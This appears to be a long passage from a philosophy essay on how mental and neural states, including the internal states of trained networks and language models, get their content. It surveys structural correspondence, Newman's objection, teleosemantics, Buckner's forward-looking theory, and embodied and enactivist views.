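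D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log [ q(z) / p(z|x) ]

Suppose our learner hears a faint tone that could be A or B. Its model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, but its quick estimate is 0.5 for each. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 using natural logarithms. It would be zero if the estimate matched the model.

This helps a learner check its inferences, but both probabilities come from the learner, so the divergence can be zero even when the model is wrong about the building. Kiefer and Hohwy recognise this and define a second, objective measure based on correspondence with the facts. To apply it, we need to know which facts the model is about, and we can't learn that from the divergence.

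### Cells that model the source of a correlation

In *On thinking of kinds*, Dan Ryder (2006) gives a more detailed account of how a brain might build the right structure without a teacher. He bases it on SINBAD ("Set of INteracting Backpropagating Dendrites"), a theory of pyramidal cells, which make up most of the neurons in the cerebral cortex. Each cell receives signals through several main branches, called principal dendrites. According to the theory, each of these dendrites adjusts its connections until it contributes the same amount of activity as the others.

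A cell might have two of these dendrites, one that receives a signal whenever there is a green ball and another that receives a signal whenever there is a whistle. They may match once by coincidence, but the next ball will probably come without a whistle, and no adjustment can make them match reliably. If the first dendrite also receives a signal for beaks and the second a signal for feathers, they can match by strengthening these connections and weakening the others, because things with beaks usually have feathers. Each dendrite's activity serves as the target for the other, without any label or reward.

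The cell now responds to birds. Ryder calls birds the *source* of the correlation, because the shared ancestry of birds explains why beaks and feathers occur together. Each dendrite can also combine signals. If one learns to respond to "a bird or George Washington, but not both" and the other to "round and silvery", the cell will respond to American quarters. When many cells adjust in this way, partly to signals from one another, their connections come to mirror the relations among the sources. The network can then fill in what it hasn't observed, much as someone can work out the temperature of tap water from the positions of the two knobs.

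This gives Ryder an answer to the disjunction problem. He can say that the cell represents birds rather than beaks or feathers because interacting with sources, not just their signs, makes this kind of network good at prediction.

Ryder doesn't claim that the structure represents birds by itself. A map of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, might fit Blow-me-down, Newfoundland, equally well, but it is still a map of Oconomowoc. A piece of wallpaper with the same lines isn't a map of anywhere. Ryder imagines a machine that makes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and produces a small plastic model. The model represents the object used as its template, but only the object's shape, because the machine's designers built it to copy shapes. If part of the machine falls off and leaves a lump on a model aeroplane, the model misrepresents the aeroplane's shape. In the same way, a cell's content depends on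 what shaped the cell and on what evolution selected the cortex to do.

Swampman is a standard test for theories like this. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* applies the SINBAD theory to this case. Swampman's brain matches the world as well as Davidson's does, which explains how he finds his way around Davidson's house. But nothing served as a template for his cells, so they have no determinate content, only content that we can assign for convenience. The strong claim about structure implies that his states do have determinate content, since they have the same relations as Davidson's.

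Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, agrees that SINBAD shows how cells can come to correspond to sources of correlation, but argues that it can explain misrepresentation without appealing to functions. Content would then depend on one less thing besides structure, though it would still depend on history if a cell's source is whatever produced the correlations it learned from.

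### Is similarity of content circular?

If a state's content is its position in a whole structure, a change anywhere in the structure could affect the content of every state in it. Suppose one learner knows only the ring of rooms, and another has also found the side room. The second learner's state for tone C has a relation to the side room that the first learner's state lacks. We still want to say that both states represent the same room.

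Churchland answers this sort of difficulty by saying that two learners can have similar contents without having identical ones. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore think this answer is circular. To call two contents similar, we must say in what respect. If two people's ideas of a tomato are similar because both are near "red", then "red" must already mean the same to both people, which is the sameness of content that similarity was supposed to replace.

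Edmund Husserl had made a related argument against the theory that we get general ideas by noticing similarities. A red triangle is like a red square in colour and like a green triangle in shape. Grouping it with the square yields the idea of red only if we group by colour, which already requires the sort of idea the theory is meant to explain. If we say that grouping by colour just means grouping in a way that is similar to our earlier groupings, we then have to say in what respect the groupings are similar, and so on without end.

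The circularity is a real problem for any theory that labels the axes of a network's space with contents such as "red" or "round". It is less of a problem for distances, because similarity between vehicles doesn't presuppose content. A program can calculate the distance between two points without any information about what they represent, and a researcher can compare the distances in two networks without labelling any axis in either. Whether such a comparison shows that the networks represent the same things is a separate question.

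But we still need a reason to care about some distances and not others. In the earlier word counts, "spoon" was almost as close to "tea" as "coffee" was, until we added a column for "brew". Cosine also ignores a vector's length, which other measures take into account. If we choose our columns and our measure because they put the drinks together, our reasoning is circular, because we are using content to find the structure. We could avoid this by choosing the measure that later parts of the network respond to, but the account then also depends on how the system uses its states.

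### Newman's objection

In the nine-room building, only one of the 362,880 possible assignments was correct. We got that result by deciding beforehand that the tones go with rooms and that doors are the relation to preserve. Newman's objection is that structure alone doesn't determine either choice.

Newman was responding to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman took this to mean that some relation among unperceived things gives them a certain structure, and that we know nothing else about this relation. He replied that such a relation always exists, as long as there are enough things.

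We can pair nine teacups with the nine tones in any way we like, and call two cups "linked" if their tones can follow each other. The teacups then have the same structure as the tones. In the logic Russell used, any set of pairs is a relation, so "linked" counts as one even if it may seem artificial. On the strong claim about structure, our learner therefore represents the teacups just as well as it represents the building.

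The same thing happens if we insist on rooms. Six rooms can form a ring in 60 ways, depending on which rooms count as neighbours. The doors connect them in only one of these ways, and 12 assignments of tones preserve that ring. A different set of 12 preserves each of the other rings, which accounts for all 720 assignments (60 × 12). Every assignment therefore preserves some ring. In the nine-room building, which has no symmetry, each of the 362,880 assignments preserves a different relation.

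Structural knowledge can still be informative. Six rooms make 15 pairs, and each pair either has a door between them or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible layouts. Learning that the *doors* form a ring rules out all but 60 of them, whereas learning only that *some relation* forms a ring rules out none. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, draws a similar distinction between two readings of the objection. On the first, we know only that suitable relations exist, and so know only how many things there are, while on the second, our knowledge singles out a particular structure and is far from trivial. A defender of structural content needs something like the second reading, and so has to explain what picks out the doors, rather than some other relation, as the relevant one.

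### Replies that restrict the relation

Newman anticipated the reply that only natural relations count, so that "has a door to" qualifies because it describes a real feature of the building, while "linked" doesn't because we made it up. Suppose there are four events, named a, α, β and γ, and the structure requires a relation that holds between a and each of the other three but between no other pair. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation, and it is real, so we would have to exclude it for being unimportant. But under Russell's theory, we know only which things these relations hold between, so we have no way to judge their importance.

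This argument is strong against Russell, who was trying to explain what we can *know*, but weaker against a theory of content. A natural relation might determine what a state represents even if nobody could say which relations are natural, just as a person has particular parents even if nobody can trace them.

But the same structure of natural relations can occur in many places. Newman mentions four people each of whom knows exactly two of the others, which gives them the structure of a ring. Six such people in a ring would match our six rooms. Even the nine-room building has the same structure as the nine carbon atoms in a molecule of 2-ethyltoluene, a liquid found in petrol. Six of the atoms form a ring, one is attached to a ring atom, and a chain of two is attached to the neighbouring ring atom. A chemical bond is at least as natural a relation as a door. If natural structure were enough,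 our learner would represent the carbon atoms in every such molecule.

A larger structure would match fewer things by accident. Mamak and Miłkowski describe systems that use several correspondences at once and check them for inconsistencies. A learner that could smell the rooms as well as hear them might notice that its two maps disagreed. But we can treat the two maps as one larger structure, and another building with the same layout, sounds and smells would match that too. The appeal to natural relations also leaves the content undetermined, and it still counts as "structure alone" because it adds nothing about the learner's past or behaviour.

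A more obvious reply is that the tones come from the rooms, not from the petrol or the teacups. Isaac argues that the charge of triviality misunderstands what people mean by an isomorphism. They assume that both sides already have a structure and that some mechanism connects them. Nobody would conclude that whole numbers and fractions have the same order just because we could invent a new order for the fractions. His example is David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work in the 1950s, when they recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They knew that signals travelled from the eye to these cells, so they had a reason to look for a correspondence before they knew which features of a scene the cells responded to. Spots of light produced no response, but a cell fired when someone pushed a slide too far into the projector and a line moved across the cat's view.

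Sensory causes do exclude the molecules and the teacups. Suppose that, in the plain ring, causal contact also ties tone A to its room. This reduces the 12 possible assignments to 2. If contact ties B to its room as well, only 1 is left, so the learned relations settle which rooms the other four tones stand for. (Tying D instead of B would have left both assignments, because D is directly opposite A.) In a mixed theory, a few causal ties can therefore combine with learned structure to give content to many states that have no such tie.

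But content then depends on causes as well as structure. An identical learner in an identical building elsewhere would represent that other building, because different rooms caused its states. Knowing the causes also doesn't settle which stage of the causal chain a state represents. If each room has a loudspeaker, the loudspeakers form the same pattern as the rooms, and so do the vibrations they produce at the learner's ear. We can't use structure to decide among these stages, because each passes the pattern on to the next. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) goes further and argues that Newman's objection can be extended to challenge every causal theory of perception.

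The remaining reply is to count only the relations that a system uses. "Uses" could mean two things. On the first reading, a relation counts if it holds among the learner's own states and affects its processing. If nothing in the learner responds to how strong its states are, but something responds to which ones can follow which, then only "can follow" counts. This reading arguably still relies on structure alone, since it concerns only what happens inside the learner. It also answers part of the worry about choosing a measure of distance. But it restricts R and leaves S as it was, so "can follow" still matches the linked teacups. Shea, in work on how representations are organised, adds that a useful organisation need not itself represent anything. For example, relations among representations may help a system to perform addition without standing for any relation in the world.

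"Use" might instead mean that the match between the two structures explains why the learner succeeds at something. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another. On some models of route planning, activity spreads through these connections and traces the shortest way to a goal. The plan works because the connections match the layout of the rat's surroundings, and would fail if they matched only some unrelated set of objects. Williams reports broad agreement that a match grounds content only if it plays this sort of role, known as exploitation.

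This gives a principled reason to choose doors over invented relations, but it depends on the learner's tasks and what counts as success at them, neither of which is part of the learned structure. It can also exclude correspondences that we might expect to count. For example, researchers have found that a language model's states for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Williams points out that this may be only because the states match patterns in the text, which in turn match the colours. If the match with the text is enough to explain how well the model predicts words, then even a close match with the colours isn't yet a reason to say that the model represents colours.

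## The case that content requires use and correction

Many philosophers think that a state is about something only if a system uses it to do something that can succeed or fail. For example, a rat that plans a route with its inner map will either reach its food or end up somewhere else. On this view, the state's content depends on what has to be true for the system to succeed.

The best-known theories of this kind belong to teleosemantics, which holds that a state's content depends on what evolution, learning or training selected it to do. These theories borrow a notion of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept past animals alive and so explains why animals have hearts today. A heart that doesn't pump is defective, whether or not anyone has a purpose in mind for it. If an internal state can have a function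 in this sense, it can also fail to perform it, which gives a theory of content a way to define error without presupposing meaning.

These theories apply to the unit that fires at horses and at cows in fog only if its firing is used for something. Suppose engineers build its network into a farm robot that inspects horseshoes. When the unit fires, the robot rolls towards whatever is in front of its camera, and it gets a reward if it finds a horseshoe there.

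### Dretske: why the connection exists

Dretske's early proposal, that a unit means whatever it correlates with during training, faced a problem because cows in fog could have appeared during training too. By 1988 he had a different theory, in which the unit's activity at first has no effect on behaviour. Learning then gives it control over a movement, because its activity correlates with conditions in which that movement is useful. Dretske holds that this recruitment gives the unit the function of indicating those conditions. He calls the unit's activity the *triggering* cause of the movement, since it starts the wheels on a particular occasion. The *structuring* cause is what the unit indicated during learning, which explains why the unit is connected to the wheels at all.

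Suppose that during this learning the unit fires 90 times for horses with shoes, 5 times for horses without shoes and 5 times for cows in fog. Only the horses with shoes bring a reward.

| Candidate content | Firings it covers | Share of those firings that bring a reward |
|---|---|---|
| horse or cow in fog | 100 | 90% |
| horse-like outline | 100 | 90% |
| horse | 95 | 95% |
| horse with shoes | 90 | 100% |

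Dretske can count the five cows as errors, even though they turned up during learning, because they did nothing to connect the unit to the wheels and the wasted trips probably weakened the connection. If content depended on covariance alone, *horse or cow in fog* would again be a better candidate for the unit's content than *horse*.

*Horse* doesn't come first in either column. *Horse with shoes* and *anything with horseshoes on* both predict the reward better. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) describes the same difficulty with a bird that eats flies. The state that controls its pecking might indicate a housefly, a fly, prey or a small dark moving speck, and reward learning is sensitive only to how well each of these correlates with the reward.

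Buckner thinks Dretske faces a dilemma. Requiring a state N to indicate a condition F perfectly during learning, so that P(F|N) = 1, narrows down the content but allows no errors until learning is over, and real learners make mistakes throughout. Allowing a weaker correlation leaves room for errors, but then too many conditions qualify as the content. In a passage that Buckner quotes, Dretske himself admits that without a determinate function, we can excuse any error by changing what the state is supposed to indicate.

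### Millikan: what the consumer needed

Ruth Millikan starts from a state's consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Shea explains the idea with honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly off to a place that depends on the pattern of the dance. Bees still respond this way because such flights led earlier bees to nectar and helped their hives survive. As an instruction, the dance means *fly to that place*, because that is what the other bees evolved to do in response. As a report, it means *there is nectar at that place*, because the flights helped only when nectar was there.

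A consumer theory doesn't require a state to correlate strongly with what it represents. Suppose a rabbit has an alarm state that makes it run, and a fox is present for only 5 alarms in every 100. If a run uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put near a fox would do harm equal to losing 100 units, then 100 runs use 100 units and save 500. The state can mean *fox* even though it is wrong 95 times out of 100.

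In our robot, the consumer is the routine that drives up to an animal and inspects its feet. This routine has succeeded only when there were horseshoes to inspect, so the unit means something like *horseshoes here*. Responding to the cow in fog is therefore an error, and so is responding to the unshod horse. Suppose the same signal also goes to a tractor that has learned to brake for large animals. Braking succeeds if there is a large animal ahead, so for this consumer, responding to the cow isn't an error. The unit now has two contents, although it responds to the same things as before.

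This makes the disjunction problem much more manageable, because content depends on what the consumer needed, and the robot never needed a cow. It is less clear how the theory applies to human beliefs. As Shea points out, if we use beliefs for reasoning of every kind, it is hard to find a condition that each belief's consumers specifically need. The belief that there is a horse in the field could help someone plan a ride, win a bet or avoid an allergic reaction.

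### Shea: what explains success at the task

Shea himself asks which facts we need to explain how a system performs its task. He imagines a device with two input screens that show blobs. The device cuts each blob into as many pieces as there are blobs on the other screen, then joins the pieces in pairs, one from each screen. If the first screen has two blobs with a total area of 5, and the second has three with a total area of 4, the output is six blobs with a total area of 9.

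The device has both multiplied 2 by 3 and added 5 and 4. It is an adder for a printer who wants to know how much ink two patterns will take, and a multiplier for a teacher who shows it to children learning multiplication. The task also affects what the vehicles are, since the borders between blobs matter for multiplying but not for adding.

On this approach, content depends on *exploited* relations, the ones that explain the system's success. These can be correlations, as in our unit, or structural correspondences, as in the rat's map. Shea doubts that a single kind of relation grounds content in every system.

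The unit's correlation with horses explains how the robot finds horseshoes, because most horses on the farm wear shoes. The unit correlates most closely with certain patterns of pixels, but that correlation doesn't explain the robot's success. Whether the unit means *horse* or *horse with shoes* may depend on the rest of the robot. If a second unit responds to metal near the ground, and the robot stops to inspect an animal only when both units fire, we can explain its success in two steps, with one unit finding horses and the other finding shoes. This gives us a reason to choose *horse* for the first unit, which the reward counts alone did not.

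### Swampman and the missing past

All three theories tie content to history, so they face the Swampman objection. Swampman behaves just as Davidson does, but the theories imply that his states have no content because he has no past.

Shea replies to this objection in his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* and accepts part of it. Landau and Keren report that, for Shea, a new Swampman has no settled content, but can acquire it once he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can therefore come from evolution, learning, design or a state's contribution to the survival of the individual that has it.

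Suppose lightning assembles an exact copy of our robot, and on its first morning the copy rolls towards a cow in the fog. Nothing in its past makes this a search for horses rather than for large animals in general, so there is no fact yet about whether it has made a mistake. After a few weeks of rewards for horseshoes, there is such a fact. Presumably the copy's connections don't have to change during those weeks, as long as the rewards are part of the reason they last.

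Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise hold that if a language model's random starting settings happened to match those of a trained model, the untrained model's states would have no content. They think even brief training from that point would begin to provide some.

It still seems odd that Swampman's first apparent thought about a house is about nothing, while a similar thought a week later is about a house. But the theory no longer implies that he could live for decades as a competent adult without a single thought that has content, which was the hardest implication to accept. The remaining oddity concerns a short period in an imaginary creature's life, and it may not be enough reason to reject a theory that handles real cases well.

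### Is prediction training a kind of selection?

If learning can provide functions, unlabelled learning might provide them too. To see how, we can go back to the network as it was before the robot, when all it did was predict the next patch of a photograph. Say that one connection, of strength w, runs from our unit to the part of the network that predicts whether the next patch will show a mane. When the unit fires, the predicted probability of a mane is

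p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After each photograph, training changes the connection by

Δw = η (y − p)

where y is 1 if the patch does show a mane and 0 if it doesn't, and η sets the size of the step. This is the change that reduces the loss. If w starts at 0, p is 0.5, and with η = 0.1 a mane raises w by 0.05 while its absence lowers w by the same amount.

Suppose 95 in every 100 firings come before a mane and the other 5 are responses to cows in fog. The connection grows until p is about 0.95 and w is about 2.94. At that point the 95 manes raise w by 95 × 0.05η = 4.75η and the 5 cows lower it by 5 × 0.95η = 4.75η, so w stops growing.

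The final strength of the connection is the sum of all these changes, each of which depended on how a prediction turned out. We can therefore explain why the connection exists by what it did in the past, as we can with a heart. Natural selection works on a population of competing variants, while this procedure adjusts a single network, but so did the learning that connected the unit to the robot's wheels. Anyone who accepts reward learning as a source of functions would need some other reason to exclude prediction.

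Because the loss also scores every prediction, the network has both a history of selection and a standard it can fail to meet. It is harder to say whether that standard concerns horses or only patches.

### Buckner's forward-looking theory

Buckner's theory is the most developed attempt to derive content about things in the world from prediction errors. Dretske and Millikan base a state's content on its past, while Buckner bases it on what learning is leading the state to track. On his theory, the content of a state N that currently responds to features F in an environment E is the property F+ that N would probably come to track better in E if properly working error correction changed N at all.

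This gives a natural description of children's mistakes. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. We expect her to learn the difference between cats and tigers, as other children do, so on Buckner's theory her idea already meant *cat* and she was wrong about the tiger. A theory based on her past abilities might say that her idea covered both animals and that she was right, since she had never been able to tell them apart. On Buckner's theory, our unit likewise already means *horse* if further training would make it distinguish horses from foggy cows.

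Buckner illustrates the learning process with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a kind of autoencoder that predicts the next state of its input. Prediction errors push it to separate situations that lead to different outcomes. Like other autoencoders, it also has to compress, so it merges situations that lead to the same outcome. Over time, its states tend to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together, and in the environments of simple animals these clusters mostly belong to natural kinds.

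The definition might look circular, since it explains content by error correction, and detecting an error seems to require knowing the content. Buckner answers with the example of an animal that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. From what it has learned before, the animal expects feathers and quacking. When the decoy doesn't quack, the animal's prediction fails and it adjusts, for instance by giving more weight to sound. It can do this without being told that the object isn't a duck and without knowing where its learning will end up.

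According to Fodor, a frog that snaps at small metal pellets will go on snapping at them forever, while a person who mistakes a speck for a fly can correct the mistake. Buckner concludes that because the frog can't correct its mistake, the frog's state doesn't have the content *fly*. The frog may still have a more basic kind of content that evolution can supply.

The theory also bears on a long dispute about whether animals understand what others can see. Ravens guard their hidden food more carefully when a rival is watching, but sceptics say they respond only to the direction of the rival's gaze. In an experiment by Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, ravens first learned to look through a peephole and steal food that an experimenter had hidden. Later, each raven hid its own food next to a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens had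 no gaze to follow, but they behaved as they did when a rival watched through an open window. They didn't do this when both the window and the peephole were closed. Buckner thinks this supports the claim that their state was about *seeing*, because it could come to respond to a new sign of being seen. A sceptic could add "or an open peephole" to the content, but would then have to explain why the ravens responded to the peephole when they had never hidden food near one before.

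Artificial networks raise a difficulty that animals mostly don't. Engineers usually freeze a network's settings when training ends. After that, like the frog, the network can't learn from its mistakes, so a horse unit that fires at cows in fog will keep doing so. Either the unit loses the content *horse* when training stops, or its content depends on what more training would have done. The first option seems arbitrary, and the second makes content depend on learning that the network can no longer do.

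### Information plus selection in language models

Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this difficulty by appealing to a model's history. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, they argue that a language model's states can be about the world if those states carry information about it and a history of selection has given them the function of doing so.

They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write about what they have seen, done and been told, so a model trained on text has an indirect connection to the things people write about. In a later post they compare this to how we learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and other people, although a language model has no other source.

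Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet the second condition. Fine-tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a simple case, judges compare two answers to a question and choose the more accurate one, and training then makes that kind of answer more probable. If one answer is that a horse has one toe on each foot and the other is that it has two, the judges should choose the first. Training then strengthens the internal states that helped produce that answer. The answer is better because horses do have one toe on each foot, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the world.

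But the judges can only choose the answer they believe. If most of them thought that horses had two toes, training would favour the wrong answer. "True" fits most of the answers that training favoured, but "accepted by the judges" fits all of them, so we have the robot's problem again. A defender can answer, as Dretske could about the cows, that the judges' mistakes aren't why developers use the procedure. This seems reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the developers wanted.

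More importantly for unlabelled learning, a judge's choice is a target from outside the data. If a language model's states acquire content only through fine-tuning, this supports the view that content needs correction and doesn't help Korbak. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training should determine whether a model has content, when most of its abilities already come from prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how impressive the system is. In a comment on their post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it behaves successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has some very simple content, since they don't think content requires a mind or understanding.

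Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. There are far more possible descriptions than situations. If a model had to handle 1,000 situations, each with 1,000 possible descriptions, memorising the descriptions would take a million entries. Tracking the situation would take 1,000 states and some general knowledge of how people describe things. Training may therefore favour states that track the situation, because they are an efficient way to predict the text. They find this most plausible in areas with strict rules, such as board games, where networks trained only to predict moves do come to encode the position on the board.

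Their claim that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for content follows from this account. A language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller gains no content from the robot's movements if those movements did not help shape the model's states. The later post contrasts this with newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Some of these systems' states persist because they help the robot act successfully, so the body contributes to content by affecting which states training selects.

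Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the only kind of grounding that matters here is the connection between a state and what it refers to, but says that explaining that connection for language models is still an unsolved problem.

### The next patch or the horse?

The main objection to counting prediction as a source of content is that the loss compares patches only with other patches, never with a horse. Even the foggy cow isn't clearly a failure by this standard. If the network has only our unit to base its prediction on, a probability of 0.95 for a mane is the best prediction it can make, even though it will produce a large loss in 5 cases out of 100. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 95% chance of rain hasn't necessarily misjudged anything on the occasional dry day.

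The unit could still be about something other than patches, because the criterion a process selects by can differ from what the selected states are about. Natural selection depends on survival and reproduction, but the rabbit's alarm state is about foxes, because detecting foxes is how it helped rabbits survive. In the same way, detecting horses might be how the unit reduced the loss. There was usually a horse in front of the camera, and the horse produced both the patches that set the unit off and the mane that came next.

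But fakes matter differently for the rabbit's alarm and our unit. Rabbits benefited from escaping real foxes, so running from a cardboard one does a rabbit no good. A lifelike statue of a horse, however, has a mane where a horse has one, so a network that predicts the mane gets as low a loss as it would for a living horse. Training on prediction therefore doesn't favour units that exclude statues. The loss fell because horse-like patches came next, and the explanation doesn't seem to need the horse itself.

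Buckner has a partial answer. The decoy duck fails to fool the animal because the animal also expects to hear it quack, and the more kinds of input a learner has to predict, the harder it is to fool. A network that had to predict video and sound would do worse on a horse statue, which never moves or whinnies. Buckner also holds that the incoming signals already have simple contents, such as *quacking* or *feathers*, so an animal whose prediction fails is wrong about quacking and not just about its own next input. But animals get these simpler contents from evolution and basic reward learning. A network that starts from random settings and learns only from photographs has neither, so it can't get content from its inputs in this way.

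This also suggests why board games are a good case for Coelho Mollo and Millière. In chess, for example, the moves so far completely determine where the pieces are, so there is nothing like the statue for a network to confuse with the real thing. Most text and photographs don't determine what they describe or show in this way. A false report can contain the same words as a true one, and if the same words usually follow both, the two reports are equally useful for prediction.

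Prediction error therefore seems to supply a standard of correctness, but only for differences that show up in the data. Our unit might well have a content such as *thing with the outward shape of a horse*, which applies correctly to both a living horse and a good statue. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of trained networks are partly or fully "alien" in this way and don't match human concepts. That would still be content, since the unit could be wrong, for instance about the cow in fog. But we would need a further argument to show that the unit represents a shape in the field and not just the patches that such a shape produces.

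## The case that content begins in action or social practice

Some theorists think a creature's states have content because of what it can do and what happens when it does it. Someone who pats a lifelike statue of a horse will soon discover that it isn't a horse. A network that only predicts patches of photographs can't discover mistakes this way, and these theorists think that is why its states aren't about horses. Hutto and Myin think even the ability to act and discover such mistakes isn't enough, because content arises only once people hold one another to shared standards of truth.

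### Bickhard: the outcomes of possible actions

The psychologist Mark Bickhard sets out his theory, interactivism, in *The interactivist model* (2009) and other works. Suppose a frog's visual system enters state A when a fly goes past and state B when a heron's shadow does. These states distinguish two kinds of situation, but Bickhard doesn't think this makes them representations, since the frog can't work out from state A what caused it.

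State A becomes a representation when it prepares the frog for an action with a certain outcome, such as flicking its tongue to the left and then eating. This anticipation presupposes that the frog is in a situation where flicking leads to eating. It is true if the frog is in such a situation, and false if the frog flicks its tongue and nothing edible arrives. The frog can register the failure without comparing state A with the fly, because it only needs to register that the outcome it was ready for hasn't occurred. The theory therefore plausibly meets Wu's demand that a failure count as one within the system's own organisation.

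Bickhard explains richer contents as combinations of many anticipations. A small child looking at a toy block anticipates what she will see if she turns it and what she will feel if she squeezes it. These anticipations form a web, since each action makes others possible. The web survives if she carries the block to another room, but not if someone burns it. For Bickhard, representing the block consists in having such a web.

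Bickhard defines a process's function by what it contributes now to keeping a system going, not by its history, so Swampman isn't a problem for his theory. A candle flame keeps itself alight by melting wax and drawing in air. A bacterium can also adjust to its situation, by swimming on while the sugar concentration around it rises and tumbling in a new direction when the concentration isn't rising. Swampman's anticipations help keep him alive from his first minute, so they have content from the start.

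It is less clear that the theory needs action. Our next-patch predictor also anticipates something, and its loss goes up when something else arrives. One difference is that the child anticipates what would happen if she took any of many actions, though she will take only one, while the predictor anticipates only what comes next. But this is a difference in what they anticipate. If a failed anticipation is enough to make a state false, a passive predictor can have false states too.

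Action doesn't entirely solve the problem of fakes either. The outcome the frog anticipates has to be something it can register, such as the feeling of swallowing, and a soft pellet that tasted of fly would produce that feeling. Bickhard could reply that the pellet doesn't nourish the frog. But then the frog's need for food, rather than the outcome it anticipates, determines whether it was wrong. Action does rule out most fakes, though, because a statue would have to be very much like a horse to pass for one after someone had patted it, fed it and tried to ride it.

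### Piccinini: a simulation that needs a body

Many theorists who emphasise the body want to do without representations in the brain. Gualtiero Piccinini argues in *Situated Neural Representations* (2022) that the body's role is instead a reason to accept them, because neural representations get their content from the close interaction of nervous system, body and environment.

Piccinini thinks of the brain as running a simulation, which is a system of states that partly shares the structure of its target and can change roughly in step with it. A state of this simulation is a neural representation if the system has the function of building and maintaining the simulation of its body and environment, using it to issue commands to the muscles, and updating it from incoming signals together with its own commands. The simulation must also be able to guide behaviour when no signal is arriving from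 the target, as when someone reaches in the dark for a lamp. He takes functions to be stable contributions to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to helping others. A state's content is then the information about its target that the state has the function of carrying.

This resembles the teleosemantic theories, which Piccinini accepts can partly explain error. He thinks they have more trouble with the problem of *coordination*. A computer that reasons about animals should infer "there is a barking animal" from "there is a dog", and not "there is a meowing animal". It does so because a programmer knows what the symbols mean and writes the rules to match. A brain has no programmer, and nothing in it seems able to inspect a state and its content separately and match them up. Piccinini answers that feedback from dealing with the world shapes both the states and how the brain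 processes them, so they come to fit the same things.

This is plausible, but prediction could play much of the same role. If we trained our network on films with sound, its loss would be higher whenever it predicted meows from pictures of dogs, and training would remove the connection. Nobody would have to check what any of the network's states represented, and the network wouldn't have to act.

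The muscle commands seem more important when we ask whether a state represents a cup or only the image of a cup on the retina. When someone moves her eyes, the image moves, but the cup doesn't. A brain that keeps track of its own commands can attribute the change to the eye movement and keep the cup's simulated position the same. It can then send a hand to the cup, and the reach succeeds only if the hand meets the cup itself. This gives us a reason to say that the simulation is of the cup, and we had no reason of this kind in the case of the network's unit and the horse.

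Piccinini argues that a system with a body, an environment and feedback can have states with content that is determinate enough for its purposes. He also argues that a satisfactory theory of neural representation must appeal to all three. His case for this second claim is weaker, because even if the first is true, states might get content in other ways. One candidate is the training history of language models, which Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to. Piccinini's subject is neural representation in animals, though, and he mentions artefacts only to say that his proposal gives a hint of what building them would take.

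### Directed at the world without content

Hutto and Myin could accept most of this description of animals without accepting that the states have content. They agree that a frog targets flies, and that snapping at a pellet is a failure. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they call this directedness "ur-intentionality", from the German prefix for something original or primitive. It comes from the history of the organism and its ancestors, and it involves no claim about how things are.

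They give two reasons for not counting it as content. The first is that biologists can fully explain what the frog does without mentioning content. The second is that biological functions provide the wrong kind of standard. A heart that doesn't pump is defective, but it isn't mistaken about anything. Someone who says that the kettle has boiled, however, accepts that she must take it back if the water turns out to be cold. Hutto and Myin quote the philosopher Huw Price, who writes that language users "bind themselves, in principle, to standards beyond themselves", and they argue that the frog does not do this.

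This leaves them to explain how people came to do so. Hutto and Satne (2015), in *The natural origins of content*, recast explaining content as a question about its history. Social accounts face a circularity, because joining a practice takes intelligence. A newcomer has to recognise the other participants and notice what they allow. If all intelligence involves content, people would need content before they could have the practices that are supposed to provide it. Hutto and Satne avoid this by denying that all intelligence involves content. Children can follow someone's gaze, copy that person's actions and conform to the group while they have only contentless ur-intentionality.

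In *Do babies represent?*, Rolla describes how content might have arisen from social practice. People made stone tools together, later used clay tokens as public symbols, and then wrote and counted with symbols. Using such symbols in public gradually enabled them to think about absent things, such as next year's harvest. A child today goes through a much faster version of this process as she masters language, at around age three.

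This timing makes the account vulnerable to evidence about younger children. Renée Baillargeon and Julie DeVos showed infants of three and a half months toy carrots sliding behind a screen with a window cut in its upper half. A short carrot should stay hidden below the window, but a tall one should show through it. The infants looked longer when the tall carrot reached the other side without appearing in the window, which seems to suggest that they represented the hidden carrot. Rolla answers that their surprise could come from habit and an unfulfilled anticipation. In his view, anyone who infers a representation from the trick version and then applies that conclusion to ordinary seeing is assuming that both work in the same way.

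The bodily and social views diverge here. If an infant's watching counts as an action, then an unfulfilled anticipation is what Bickhard calls a false representation. Rolla offers such anticipation as an alternative to representation. The carrot experiment can't settle the disagreement, because on both views infants should look longer when their anticipation is unfulfilled.

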